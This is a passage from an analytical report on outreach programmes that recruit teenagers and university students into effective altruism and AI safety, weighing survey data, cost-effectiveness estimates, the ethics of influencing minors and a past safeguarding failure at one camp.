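Atlas surveyed its 2022 fellows immediately after the camp and again several months later, and more than 80% replied. They rated the camp 9 out of 10 both times. The typical fellow reported using techniques such as noticing confusion or adjusting their confidence about once a week, up from about once a month before the camp. Some of that increase may be due to students remembering noticing confusion more easily once they had learned the phrase for it. The organisers thought the experience had been fairly transformative for about 30% of fellows, or some 33 people, but called this a subjective judgement.

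Among the 329 respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 7 mentioned ESPR and 6 mentioned Atlas. Because the camps were so small, even these few mentions could be high relative to the number of students who attended. If ESPR admitted 40 students in each of the seven summers from 2016 to 2022, its 7 mentions would be 2.5% of its 280 alumni. Atlas's 6 mentions would be 5.4% of its 111 fellows. If university groups reached 10,000 students in the same period (an invented figure), their 82 mentions would be only 0.8%.

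These percentages are not success rates, because the survey did not start from lists of the camps' students. The counts leave out alumni who entered the field but ranked four other influences higher, and most Atlas fellows were probably still at school or university. The counts may also include people who taught at or worked for a camp. To find the success rate, a researcher would have to find out what each of the 111 fellows did.

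Without such a study, people have guessed, and their guesses differ widely. One commenter on Buck Shlegeris's 2020 post, *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the rest of Europe who was working full-time on EA after coming through SPARC, its European version or SHIC, a school programme with weak results. The commenter had heard that the same was true of the San Francisco Bay Area until a couple of years earlier, and inferred that under 1% of participants had converted.

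Another commenter, who had looked at similar programmes, was excited about the career paths of a third of the participants. They cautioned that there was an incentive to be optimistic, that the assessment relied on subjective judgement, and that there was no way of knowing what the participants would have done otherwise. They also thought the conversion rate was the wrong thing to measure, because a few exceptional people usually account for most of a programme's effect.

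The two estimates are compatible, because the sceptic counted full-time jobs and the optimist counted promising students. Another commenter pointed out that in 2020 most alumni of the European camp were too young to have a career. Someone else knew of at least a couple of alumni at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre, now closed. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours preferred outreach at universities, which had a better record, but said that data from SPARC could change his mind. The first European students are now between 26 and 29, so a follow-up could replace both guesses with a count.

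Nanda is probably the most prominent ESPR alumnus in AI safety. In a comment on the same post, Nanda called the camp "an incredibly positive experience" that had probably made a significant difference to the good Nanda would do over a lifetime. But Nanda encountered LessWrong before the camp and the Cambridge EA group after it, so the camp could have been decisive or only one of several routes to the same career. Nanda also knew people who had fairly bad experiences there, mostly with the rationality teaching.

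The Summer Science Program, a camp for gifted teenagers in another field, is now running a randomised study of its effects. It has taught research skills to American high school students since 1959, and its alumni call it "transformative" and "life-changing". For 2026, according to SSP International's *Evaluating the Impact of the Summer Science Program*, reviewers chose the applicants they wanted and a lottery then decided which of them got a place. Researchers planned to survey the winners and the waiting list before and after the summer. Because the two groups differ only by chance, this should be an even better test than comparing admitted students with applicants who narrowly missed out. However, the study covers scientific thinking and social skills over one summer, so it won't show who becomes a scientist.

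SPARC could copy the lottery, but would have to run it for several years to get a clear result. If 60 applicants qualified in one year and 30 won places, 9 of the winners and 3 of the losers might later enter AI safety. Even if the camp had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

### Why Atlas scored badly in a cost comparison

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, estimated how much technical safety research Atlas and several university programmes would produce for their cost. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI systems robust to deliberate attempts to fool them. For each participant the Center calculated:

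QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence reflects how likely a participant is to become a researcher, and in what role. The Center counted a professor as ten research scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a research scientist. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

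In the Center's simple example, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Because of a programme, any who do would work on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one for 58 years. Before the other adjustments, each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten add 11.6. If the programme costs $200,000, that is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
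|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

On these estimates, a student group does about 30 times as much per dollar as Atlas, partly because Atlas's participants are younger. The Center discounted research by 20% for each year's delay, and also allowed for people leaving AI and for lower productivity early in a career. These adjustments cut Atlas's score about 70-fold but the student group's only about 20-fold, because some members of the group were already doctoral students. Shlegeris's figure of 66% for a recruit four years younger assumed a discount of 10% a year. It falls to 41% at the Center's rate, and to 24% at a rate of 30%, which the Center also found plausible.

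Cost per person matters more. The Center's figures imply that Atlas had about 110 fellows at roughly $80,000 each, compared with a little over $2,000 for each member of the student group. Cutting the scholarships from $50,000 to $10,000 would save about $4.4 million and nearly double Atlas's score, but the student group would still achieve about 15 times as much per dollar.

SPARC is much cheaper. Its organisers put the cost at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students, or $3,300 to $5,000 each, in *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, a request for donations on Manifund. If a SPARC student benefited as much as an Atlas fellow does in the model, SPARC would produce roughly 75 to 115 QARYs per million dollars, not far below the student group. This estimate is too favourable if SPARC's instructors still give much of their time for free. Still,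 the Center's result is a better argument against $50,000 scholarships than against camps.

These estimates depend on guesses about how much a programme changes people, which nobody has measured. The Center called most of its assumptions first-pass guesses. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with the main organisers, who were too busy, and it leaned towards optimism where it was very unsure. It acknowledged that the final benefit could differ a thousandfold between two reasonable views of which research topics matter. The model counted only technical safety research, so a fellow who went into AI policy added nothing to the estimated benefit.

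### Influence and money at sixteen

Nanda was glad to have gone to ESPR but thought outreach to school pupils was more ethically questionable than outreach to university students, because teenagers are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. Nanda accepted that any line between the two groups was somewhat arbitrary.

One reply was that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so people in EA may as well share theirs, with care. But most teenagers never spend two weeks with adults who have planned in detail how to influence them. Another commenter thought EA's values take over more of a person's life, and are harder to give up, than most alternatives. In *Joey's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Joey objects to outreach to anyone under 20, partly because it feels like targeting the naive when the ideas should be good enough to persuade older people.

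Shlegeris's case for younger recruits shows why this is a worry. He suggested that they might be easier to convert because they "have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". Several commenters objected to the word "convert", and Shlegeris answered that it was standard marketing language. His reasoning is more troubling than the word, because if a recruiter succeeds when a listener can't yet tell a good argument from a mediocre one, and succeeds for that reason, the recruiter takes advantage of the listener and the field gains people whose agreement is weak evidence that its arguments are sound.

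The organisers' best defence is that they expose students to ideas and leave them to choose. This is more convincing if students and parents know in advance what the funders hope for. SPARC has been more explicit about AI safety in its requests to funders than in its advertising to students. Its 2026 website offers "quantitative rigor" and "personal growth", while its Manifund appeal to donors describes the teaching about AI as "more safety oriented". The grant pages were public, but a 16-year-old would have had to search for them. One commenter on Shlegeris's post noted that Shlegeris had barely considered parents, who may object when a child changes career plans or gives away pocket money after reading about EA.

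Large scholarships made the problem worse. In February 2023, a SPARC alumnus whom Atlas had turned down asked on the EA Forum why high school students needed $50,000 each when SPARC and ESPR attracted talented people without it. The alumnus had heard from friends at Atlas that many fellows' parents could already pay for university. A fellow responded with the results of Vollmer's poll. Of the 50 to 60 respondents, 7 said their parents were paying for everything, 9 already had a full scholarship, and 36 said a scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. The alumnus replied that anyone who hoped for more money had a reason to say it would help.

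Other fellows defended the scholarship as a source of freedom, because it could pay for travel, research or a gap year as well as tuition. Having $50,000 does let a teenager try things they otherwise couldn't afford, but the money also makes it harder to know what fellows think. Good students tend to agree with adults they want to please, as Peter Hurford had warned, and they have more reason to do so when those adults have paid for their education.

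Shlegeris had seen people lose interest in intellectual hobbies after joining EA, including someone who stopped doing mathematics for fun because AI safety seemed more important. He worried that a person who did this very young might miss the odd interests that would have made them a better thinker. He also feared that the rationalist community could leave young people isolated or disoriented. A former organiser of Yale's EA group thought a programme could greatly reduce the risk of students losing other interests by teaching the value of other activities. SPARC teaches topology, type theory and improvisation, and it probably broadens the interests of a student who has spent years preparing for olympiads more than it narrows them. What happens after the camp may matter more, particularly if most of a student's new friends share one view of what is worth doing.

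### The safeguarding failure at ESPR

CFAR helped run ESPR in 2017 and allowed a man to assist there. Many CFAR staff considered him manipulative at times and dismissive of ordinary ethics. In a later account of its mistakes, CFAR wrote that he invited one student, a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in, and by then the student had decided not to go.

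The student does not feel harmed, and CFAR believes no student was harmed, but it called the invitation "a clear violation of common sense ethics". It stopped inviting the man to youth programmes but still let him attend other events. In January 2018 a former partner accused him of abuse before a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. The panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders, who had not seen the allegations, followed its advice. After further allegations became public that September, CFAR found them credible and informed the ESPR students and their parents, about a year after the camp.

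CFAR blamed itself for spending plenty of time on its curriculum but little on vetting volunteers, and for having no procedures that would work even when someone was manipulating its staff. It made vetoing invitations and raising concerns easier for staff. CFAR was describing its own conduct, but it admitted much that reflected badly on it. The setting also contributed to the failure, because camps like these drew their instructors from a small circle of friends and colleagues. This brought in excellent teachers for little money but made it awkward to treat one of them as a danger.

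Shlegeris gave the risk of abuse a single sentence in his 2020 post. A commenter replied that it deserved much more, because one of the two programmes he held up as good examples had failed to protect its students from abuse. The commenter added that nobody should expand such outreach without strong assurance that organisers had learned the lessons. Although one serious lapse doesn't show how common such incidents are, that condition is fair because a camp takes on duties to children that a university reading group does not have.

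### The camps in 2026

SPARC is now an independent nonprofit. It scheduled its 2026 camp for ten days at California State University East Bay, and three of its students had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who have worked at MATS and BlueDot Impact teach the AI safety classes, and a former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets. The organisers told Manifund that they had $120,000 from quantitative trading firms and did not want those firms to be their only sponsors. Such firms compete with AI safety for mathematicians (Nanda nearly joined one), so SPARC now depends on sponsors with quite different reasons for wanting to meet its students.

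In Europe, FABRIC runs ESPR and a newer camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). Borderless' student listing *The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* describes FABRIC as a Prague nonprofit funded by Carina Initiatives. According to *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, both camps are free and take place in Somerset, England. ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19, and PAIR takes students up to age 21. PAIR covers how current AI systems work and how they relate to mathematical theories of the human mind. According to Borderless' *PAIR*, applicants must be able to program, and they complete a task and open questions, then further tasks if invited. FABRIC listed four camps for 2024, including one in Taiwan, but only two for 2026.

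The case for all of these camps is weaker if advanced AI is expected soon. If there is a 50% chance that AI will have advanced too far for the students' research to matter by the time they can start it, the expected benefit of recruiting them as researchers falls by half. This risk is much smaller for doctoral students. Vollmer and his colleagues applied similar reasoning to themselves when they left Atlas to work on AI safety. Camps can reduce the delay by admitting older students, as PAIR does, but by 19 or 20 many of those students could join a university group instead.

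## School workshops, online courses for teenagers and a youth-led campaign

Most teenagers never compete in an olympiad or hear of a camp like SPARC, and several organisers tried to reach them in other ways. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) sent instructors into ordinary classrooms around Vancouver. Leaf and Non-Trivial moved towards selective online courses, and Encode began as a campaign that teenagers ran.

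### SHIC in Vancouver's classrooms

SHIC started in 2016 as a project of Rethink Charity, an EA nonprofit. At first it asked students to run clubs using its lessons. Ninety-eight prospective club leaders had an introductory call, but only 21 students filled in the survey at the end of the course, though SHIC guessed that about 84 had finished it. In 2018 it switched to paid instructors, who gave 106 workshops to 2,580 students at 40 institutions, according to Bullock and Low's *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*.

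For 56% of these students, the programme was a single session of about 80 minutes. It opened with a "giving game", in which students compared three or four charities and chose one to receive a donation. It then covered the main ideas of EA, usually without using the name. The other 44% typically had three sessions, with time to compare causes and discuss careers. SHIC covered threats to human survival alongside global poverty and animal welfare, so it is only indirect evidence about recruiting for AI safety. Two teachers at one school found the material on human survival too alarmist for 14-year-olds. The instructors thought it more likely to reassure students, since many already believed extinction was more probable than the experts did.

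Bullock and Low, who ran SHIC, judged it by three measures. A quarter of the schools they contacted booked a workshop, which was better than they expected. Surveys before and after the workshops showed small but significant improvements on most questions about knowledge, attitudes and values. For example, students became much more likely to choose a high-impact charity. Bullock and Low acknowledged that the answers may have been affected by the students having just had a lesson from someone who clearly hoped they would make that choice.

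A follow-up survey three months later could have shown whether the changes lasted, but only 37 of 388 students had started it when Bullock and Low announced the closure, and the final count was 58 of 662. Seventeen of the 58 named a charity they wanted to support, and SHIC considered six of the choices effective. Before the workshops, the share naming an effective charity was 0.3%, so some students remembered what they had learned. But the six were under 1% of the students SHIC had emailed, and they were probably among the most interested.

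SHIC's most important measure was whether students came back. The organization sent 508 invitations to advanced workshops at a central location. Seventeen students expressed interest, five attended in November, and two of those five returned in December, on a cold, wet Sunday morning. About 62% of the email addresses came from students who had been required to give one, which makes the response look worse than it was. But even if all five were among the roughly 190 students who had volunteered an address, fewer than 3% of that group attended.

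SHIC wound down its workshops in the spring of 2019. Without returning students, it was harder to persuade donors to fund the programme, and its parent organisation had other projects that could use the staff. Low said afterwards that the team could have learned the same thing sooner by planning for long-term engagement from the start, instead of spending the first months getting into schools and running surveys.

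### Hard to recruit, or barely recruited?

SHIC may show that teenagers make poor recruits, because they are busy, can't travel easily, and are years away from the decisions they are being asked to think about. It may instead show that 80 minutes in a compulsory maths class would do little for anybody. Bullock and Low guessed that the students had too little time, that email was a bad way to reach them, and that they were less interested than their survey answers had suggested.

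A commenter on the announcement was frustrated by the decision to stop, arguing that SHIC had failed to produce a particular kind of evidence, which is different from failing. The commenter thought SHIC should have kept experimenting and asked teachers to help measure the results. Low replied that the team and its funders had to ask whether the work was worth continuing compared with other uses of their time and money, and "the answer was 'probably not'". The absence of returning students after one year doesn't rule out effects that appear at university, but a funder with other options could still reasonably decide to stop.

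The low turnout is also about what we would expect if SHIC had persuaded nobody. If one teenager in 500 is already willing to give up a weekend morning to rank the world's problems, a programme that taught 2,580 ordinary students would meet about five of them. On this view, SHIC was an expensive way to find people who were already inclined to take an interest, and most of the other students' survey answers reflected politeness.

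Two other projects from the same period help to separate the effect of age from the effect of brief contact, though imperfectly. Before she managed SHIC, Low taught 16-hour courses on the same material to 41 senior pupils at the New Zealand girls' school where she worked. Two stayed involved who probably wouldn't have otherwise, and one of these gave up plans for medical school to study microbiology, hoping to work on global public health risks. That is a far better rate than SHIC's, with pupils of the same age. Low came to think it depended on her already knowing the pupils and being there afterwards to remind and help them.

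Contrary evidence comes from the Run to Better Days, an annual charity relay by Australian medical students. Its volunteers had given talks on global poverty to about 35,000 people, some 70% of them school pupils, but knew of only two listeners whom a talk had affected significantly, both at university. This looks like an effect of age, since the talks were short for everyone, but the two were not random listeners. One had been at a global health conference, and the other had already read the book behind the talk. The organisers had also done little systematic follow-up, and medical students are more likely to hear what became of other medical students than of school pupils hundreds of kilometres away.

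By 2019, people at SHIC and smaller projects had together put more than five years of full-time work into EA outreach at schools. They could identify three students who had joined a university group or changed career plans because of it. Low still thought school outreach could work if it attracted "highly promising students" to a longer programme, which Leaf and Non-Trivial have since tried.

### Leaf and its disappointing experiment

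Leaf began in 2021 with a residential course in the United Kingdom. Its first organisers wrote to about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students, all of whom attended. Jamie Harris, a former teacher who had worked at a longtermist think tank, then took over. In *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf programmes for exceptional teenagers*, Harris described the students Leaf wanted as smart, curious and "ambitiously altruistic". Harris tried several formats in turn over the next two years.

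| Leaf programme | Format | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Building a Better Future, 2021 | Residential | about 70 |
| Building a Better Future, 2022 | Residential | 174 |
| Courses on degree choice and global problems, early 2023 | Online | 138 |
| Changemakers Fellowship, summer 2023 | Residential | 755 |
| History to Shape History, late 2023 | Online | 153 |
| Courses on ethics and mathematics, history, and AI, early 2024 | Online | 1,563 |

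The 2022 course seemed to change which problems participants thought most important, but fewer of them stayed engaged than Harris had hoped. Students also showed some signs of being overwhelmed by the material.

Harris evaluated the Changemakers Fellowship with a near-miss comparison, which is very unusual in this field. Harris and the researcher Michael Noetel surveyed accepted and narrowly rejected applicants three months later and adjusted for the remaining differences between them. The fellowship had attracted more than four times as many applicants as the year before, and they were stronger, but the results were disappointing. The survey found some evidence of positive changes, but less than seemed necessary to justify the programme's cost, and Harris's estimate of its cost-effectiveness fell to about a third of the 2022 estimate. Leaf stopped prioritising residential courses.

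This is probably the most informative result on outreach to teenagers, and it deserves more attention. It would carry more weight if Harris had published the effect sizes instead of offering the details on request. Three months is also a short time, and a camp that leads to a career might show little effect by then. But other programmes also ran their surveys within months of ending, and they reported large benefits. Leaf might well have reported the same if it had surveyed only the people it accepted.

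Leaf expanded its online courses on weaker evidence. They were cheap, with the early 2024 round costing about £30,000, or £250 for each student who completed the most intensive version, compared with roughly $80,000 for each Atlas fellow. Participants in the history course reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers fellows did. This suggests that the residential setting added little, but it doesn't show that either programme had much effect, because the evidence for the online course is self-reported, and the near-miss comparison had just made such reports look unreliable.

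### What Leaf teaches now

Leaf added a course called Dilemmas and Dangers in AI in 2024, but teenagers didn't push Leaf to become an AI programme. The Mathematics of Morality received five times as many applications as the AI course in that round. The AI course did seem to keep its students interested, since 68% of them signed up for a further course, compared with 32% of those on the other two courses. Leaf did not become an AI programme, and in 2026 AI was still one of its four subjects, which also included biology.

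According to *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*, 368 of 3,901 applicants enrolled in the first round open worldwide. Leaf chose them by their answers to questions about doing good and by puzzle tests, on which they averaged the 91st percentile for adults. The course took more than 25 hours over five weeks, and 87% of students earned a certificate. Parents' fees covered the direct costs, although about 42% of families paid nothing.

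Half of the students reported no contact in the previous three months with EA, 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or the blog Astral Codex Ten, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such sources. Leaf therefore seems to find many people the community hasn't reached, though these figures would miss earlier contact, such as a pupil reading LessWrong a year before. Leaf also directs applicants to other groups in the community. Its application form alone produced about 7,000 newsletter subscriptions for six organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, and most of these subscriptions must have come from applicants Leaf turned down.

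Of the participants, 82.5% said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. This figure doesn't show whether the course made them think more alike, because it leaves out the direction of the shift. The group would be more varied if half had moved towards AI and half towards animal welfare, but less varied if nearly all had moved towards the same two or three causes. Students rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 out of 10 on average, which is moderate for a question asked just after the course.

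Leaf's completion rate shows that teenagers can find 25 hours for this material, so being busy is not enough to explain why five came to SHIC's workshop. The main difference is that Leaf's students had heard about a course, wanted to take it and done well on a test, while SHIC's were there for a social studies class. SHIC's results are a good reason not to recruit through compulsory classes. But Leaf's own experiment shows that choosing keen, able teenagers and giving them more time doesn't guarantee a large effect on them, which is a reason to doubt how much of an alumnus's later career can be credited to any course.

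### Non-Trivial

Peter McIntyre, who had started several programmes at 80,000 Hours, founded Non-Trivial for people aged 14 to 20. In *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, he offered an eight-week online programme, a $500 scholarship and up to $30,000 in prizes to students who wanted to start a research, policy or business project. By July 2022 Non-Trivial had $1 million from the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*, and its first year of fellowships drew over 25,000 applications.

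Non-Trivial reaches many students who have never been to a camp, but it looks for much the same abilities as the camps do. It advertises through the informatics olympiad and other competitions, and its 2024 fellows had an average SAT score of 1558, slightly above the Harvard average. According to *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, about 46% of fellows described themselves as female, non-binary or other, and about 14% chose an ethnicity other than Asian or white. Their projects ranged from forecasting dengue fever to detecting plant disease. One team won $17,000 for a proposal on how AI companies could protect their models from theft, and a member of that team later continued working on the subject.

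Non-Trivial surveyed 454 earlier participants, and 164 (36%) replied. Respondents mentioned a co-authored United Nations report and a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Non-Trivial also reported that 43% of the 2024 fellows who had been admitted to a university were going to an Ivy League or top-ten one, compared with 20% of the finalists, who had applied but only reached a less intensive programme. The gap doesn't show that the fellowship helped, because Non-Trivial had picked the stronger applicants as fellows and the 20% is only four people out of 20.

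The same review describes how Non-Trivial tried to limit its influence on participants. It checked whether they were "forming their own views", particularly about ideas associated with EA, then rewrote its curriculum, added more criticism of EA and made its prize rules neutral between causes. This was a sensible precaution, and more than most programmes for teenagers have done, but the organisation didn't report whether students' opinions became more varied as a result. Sponsored awards have also brought back some of the incentives, because students can see which subjects have a prize when they choose a topic. The organisers explain in *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* that eight sponsors, including MATS, BlueDot and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put their names to awards for projects in 2026.

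Non-Trivial lost its main source of funding when Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding high-school programmes. This is probably also why SPARC received an exit grant. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible still thought Non-Trivial met the bar for cost-effectiveness, so bad results don't seem to have been the reason for the withdrawal. Carina Initiatives, which also funds ESPR, has since become the anchor funder of Non-Trivial and Leaf, which now share a legal entity.

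Their joint update, *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026), comes closest to a record of what happened to the students. Of the more than 500 alumni the staff have traced, over 40 (about 8%) have a named role or fellowship at an organisation connected with EA or AI safety, such as MATS, Redwood Research or PauseAI, or help to run a university EA group. The share for AI safety alone must be lower, because the list includes animal and global health organisations. However, most of the alumni are still students, and some will enter the field later.

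Eight per cent would be remarkable for a random group of teenagers, but nobody knows what rate to expect among people chosen from thousands of applicants partly because they wanted to solve global problems. Non-Trivial could find out by comparing applicants it accepted with those it narrowly rejected. It accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants to its main course in early 2026, so many narrowly missed a place, and it has the scores to identify them. Leaf would find this harder because it now invites everyone it rejects to take the course alone, and 657 people completed it that way in the winter. Comparing its accepted and rejected applicants would therefore compare two versions of the same course.

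### Encode and the route through algorithmic bias

Encode Justice, one of the organisations on the list of alumni employers, began with a different worry, racial bias in software. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, after reading that software used to predict reoffending had wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often than white ones. California was about to vote on replacing cash bail with such software. Revanur and 15 other teenagers, mostly from her school, campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it, as Metz describes in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI* (CNN, 2021).

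Within about a year the group had 250 volunteers and had given talks to more than 3,000 high school students on topics including policing, health care and climate change. One of its grants was for $5,000. Nobody seems to have surveyed the members, but those Metz interviewed joined for reasons unrelated to mathematics or Harry Potter fan fiction. Damilola Awofisayo joined after facial-recognition software at a summer camp matched her to the wrong person and she received an ID card with someone else's picture on it.

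The Hindu later reported close to 900 active members in 30 countries, and by June 2024 the organisation had over 1,000 high school and college students. By then it also listed the loss of human control over powerful AI systems in its description of itself. Its branches could be slower to change. The North Carolina chapter's leader told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about lobbying a town council over police surveillance and collecting students' accounts of monitoring at school. EFF's *Encode Justice NC* (2024) describes the chapter's plans for campaigns on facial recognition and the surveillance of immigrants.

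Revanur's own change of mind came from using language models rather than from outreach. Friends who worried about catastrophic risks had tried to persuade her, but she told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this "did not really do much". She had assumed that the danger lay in people trusting systems that weren't good enough. Then ChatGPT came out in her first year at college, and using language models every day convinced her that she had underestimated them. This is one case, told in hindsight, and her friends' arguments may have helped her interpret what she saw. But it suggests that some people whose entry into AI safety since 2023 is credited to outreach might have entered the field anyway once they had used the technology.

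She also gave up the model that had made the group distinctive, which was organising unpaid high school and college volunteers. This was very hard, and for the results it got, "the cost-benefit analysis just wasn't really making sense". Encode now builds coalitions of groups that already have a stake in AI, including parents whose children died after using AI companions, Hollywood actors and conservative family organisations. Like SHIC, which had a different purpose, Encode could gather large numbers of teenagers but didn't find a good way to turn those numbers into the results it wanted.

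Encode has been much more successful as a professional lobby. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then SB 53, which became law the next year. SB 53 requires leading AI companies to disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers. Encode also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law requiring outside audits of the companies' safety practices, and it organised opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws.

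Encode's effect on these events is as uncertain as the effect of any camp. Revanur accepts that legislators were already more worried by the time of SB 53, and that the bill was weaker than the previous one. She argues that the earlier, failed campaign had helped SB 53, and that Encode's negotiators kept in a provision covering AI models that companies use only internally. Unlike most claims of influence in this field, the second claim is specific enough for others in the negotiations to confirm or deny.

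Encode has worked in both youth activism and AI safety, and it now gets money from funders in each field. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, lists the Omidyar Network and several youth and civic funders. Encode's *Donate* page adds the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major funders of AI safety. Encode takes no money from companies or from executives at leading AI developers. Without the dates of the grants, it is impossible to tell whether AI safety money encouraged Encode's change of focus or followed it.

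Encode's staff has changed more than its funding. It has ten people in 2026, including a lawyer who advised the deputy secretary of commerce and the former legislative aide who led work on SB 53. Two came from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Besides Revanur, at least one of the ten, co-executive director Adam Billen, was involved in the student organisation. He sat on an advisory council that Encode Justice listed when it had a thousand student members. Nobody has published what the other members went on to do.

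## Effective altruism groups at elite universities

Unlike school programmes for teenagers, effective altruism (EA) groups at universities reach people who will soon have to choose a job. In both of Open Philanthropy's surveys, the groups ranked at or near the top when respondents could name any influence. At their height, from about 2015 to 2022, they were where many students first heard a sustained case for worrying about AI, often after joining for another reason.

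### A year in a student group

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups around the world, had a standard way to start one. Two or three volunteers ran a stall at the freshers' fair, gave an introductory talk and then led an introductory fellowship, a reading course that students took on top of their degrees. In 2021, according to CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*, these courses lasted eight to ten weeks, and about 81% of participants came to at least six of the eight sessions. That is high attendance for an extracurricular course.

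Some discussion leaders at Yale knew EA only from having taken the fellowship the semester before, according to McCurdy and Woodside's *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* (2021). After the fellowship, organisers offered students one-to-one talks, a more advanced fellowship, conferences and retreats. Yale's organisers ranked these kinds of involvement, with attending one later event near the bottom and being the group's president at the top. Groups also gave away books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which is about threats to humanity's survival.

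Most student clubs rely on volunteers, but EA groups began to pay their organisers. In 2021 CEA paid potential organisers to spend eight weeks of the summer learning the work. Open Philanthropy started its University Organizer Fellowship the next year, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, told applicants to apply there instead. According to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, the fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year. It also offered them $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for running their group.

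Most of them probably received far less. Under a later pay scale, which a commenter copied from Open Philanthropy's website, part-time undergraduates in the United States earned $21 to $27 an hour. Someone who worked ten hours a week for 30 weeks would have made $6,300 to $8,100.

### From global poverty to AI safety

A student might join because she wants to reduce global poverty. The early sessions show her that some charities do far more good than others with the same money, which suggests that she should compare problems as carefully as charities. In a session on animals, she is encouraged to care about beings unlike herself. The next two sessions introduce existential risk and longtermism. If future people count as much as present ones, and there could be a vast number of them, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might matter more than all the malaria nets she could buy.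 The sixth week presents AI as a threat she should work on. In the last two weeks, she discusses her own view and hears about conferences and retreats.

This order of topics comes from Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), which parodies the fellowship at Columbia. Banerjee had just resigned after a year as president of Columbia's EA group. He admitted to exaggerating, but the parody makes the logic easy to follow. The student can accept every step and still feel that she is helping others as much as she can, which is what she came to do. She can also stop at any step, for example by doubting that anyone can predict how their work will affect the distant future.

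Banerjee thought that students who liked the early weeks but rejected the later ones often concluded that EA had no place for them. Their departure could shift a group's views even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 20 students take the fellowship and 4 of them find the AI argument convincing. If three quarters of those 4 stay in the group but only a quarter of the other 16 do, the group will have 3 members who favour AI safety and 4 who don't, and the share in favour will have risen from 20% to 43%. If members leave at the same rates the following year, the share will reach 69% among the members who choose the next syllabus.

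Organisers can speed this up by giving some students more attention than others. In the last week of one fellowship, Banerjee asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI, but Banerjee urged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships. Banerjee didn't follow up with the other three. A commenter rightly objected that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink. The lack of follow-up is more revealing, because the course had left those three interested in problems that EA also works on.

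Banerjee had changed his own mind mostly after the course. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for a conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then a retreat. Almost everyone there told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. He decided several months later that he had been swept along. People who have read the same syllabus don't form their opinions independently, and a newcomer can't easily tell how much of their agreement comes from a common source.

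At Stanford, Gabriel Mukobi cared about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Then he joined the EA club, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had made the warnings seem prescient to him. The club gave him the argument, but events outside it seem to have done much to persuade him, as they did for Sneha Revanur of Encode.

According to Banerjee, most of the highly engaged members who did not go into AI safety either had already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology and went into pandemic prevention. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the groups mainly redirected students who had not yet settled on a cause. Banerjee also suspected that he was overestimating the influence of discussion leaders, since the people who became most involved already had a similar outlook when they arrived.

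### Four universities

In the 2020 survey, 155 of the 217 respondents had been in contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 groups in total. Open Philanthropy added up the credit they gave each group, both with and without weighting respondents by the expected value of their careers.

| Groups | Share of all credit to groups, unweighted | Share of all credit to groups, weighted |
|---|---|---|
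| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| The ten groups with the most credit | 63% | 73% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Groups at four universities received about 70% of the credit that went to all university groups. Part of the reason is that those groups had existed for much longer, while some at other top universities did not start until 2016 or later. Most of the effects in the survey date from 2015 to 2018, so a group that started in 2017 had hardly any time to influence any of the respondents.

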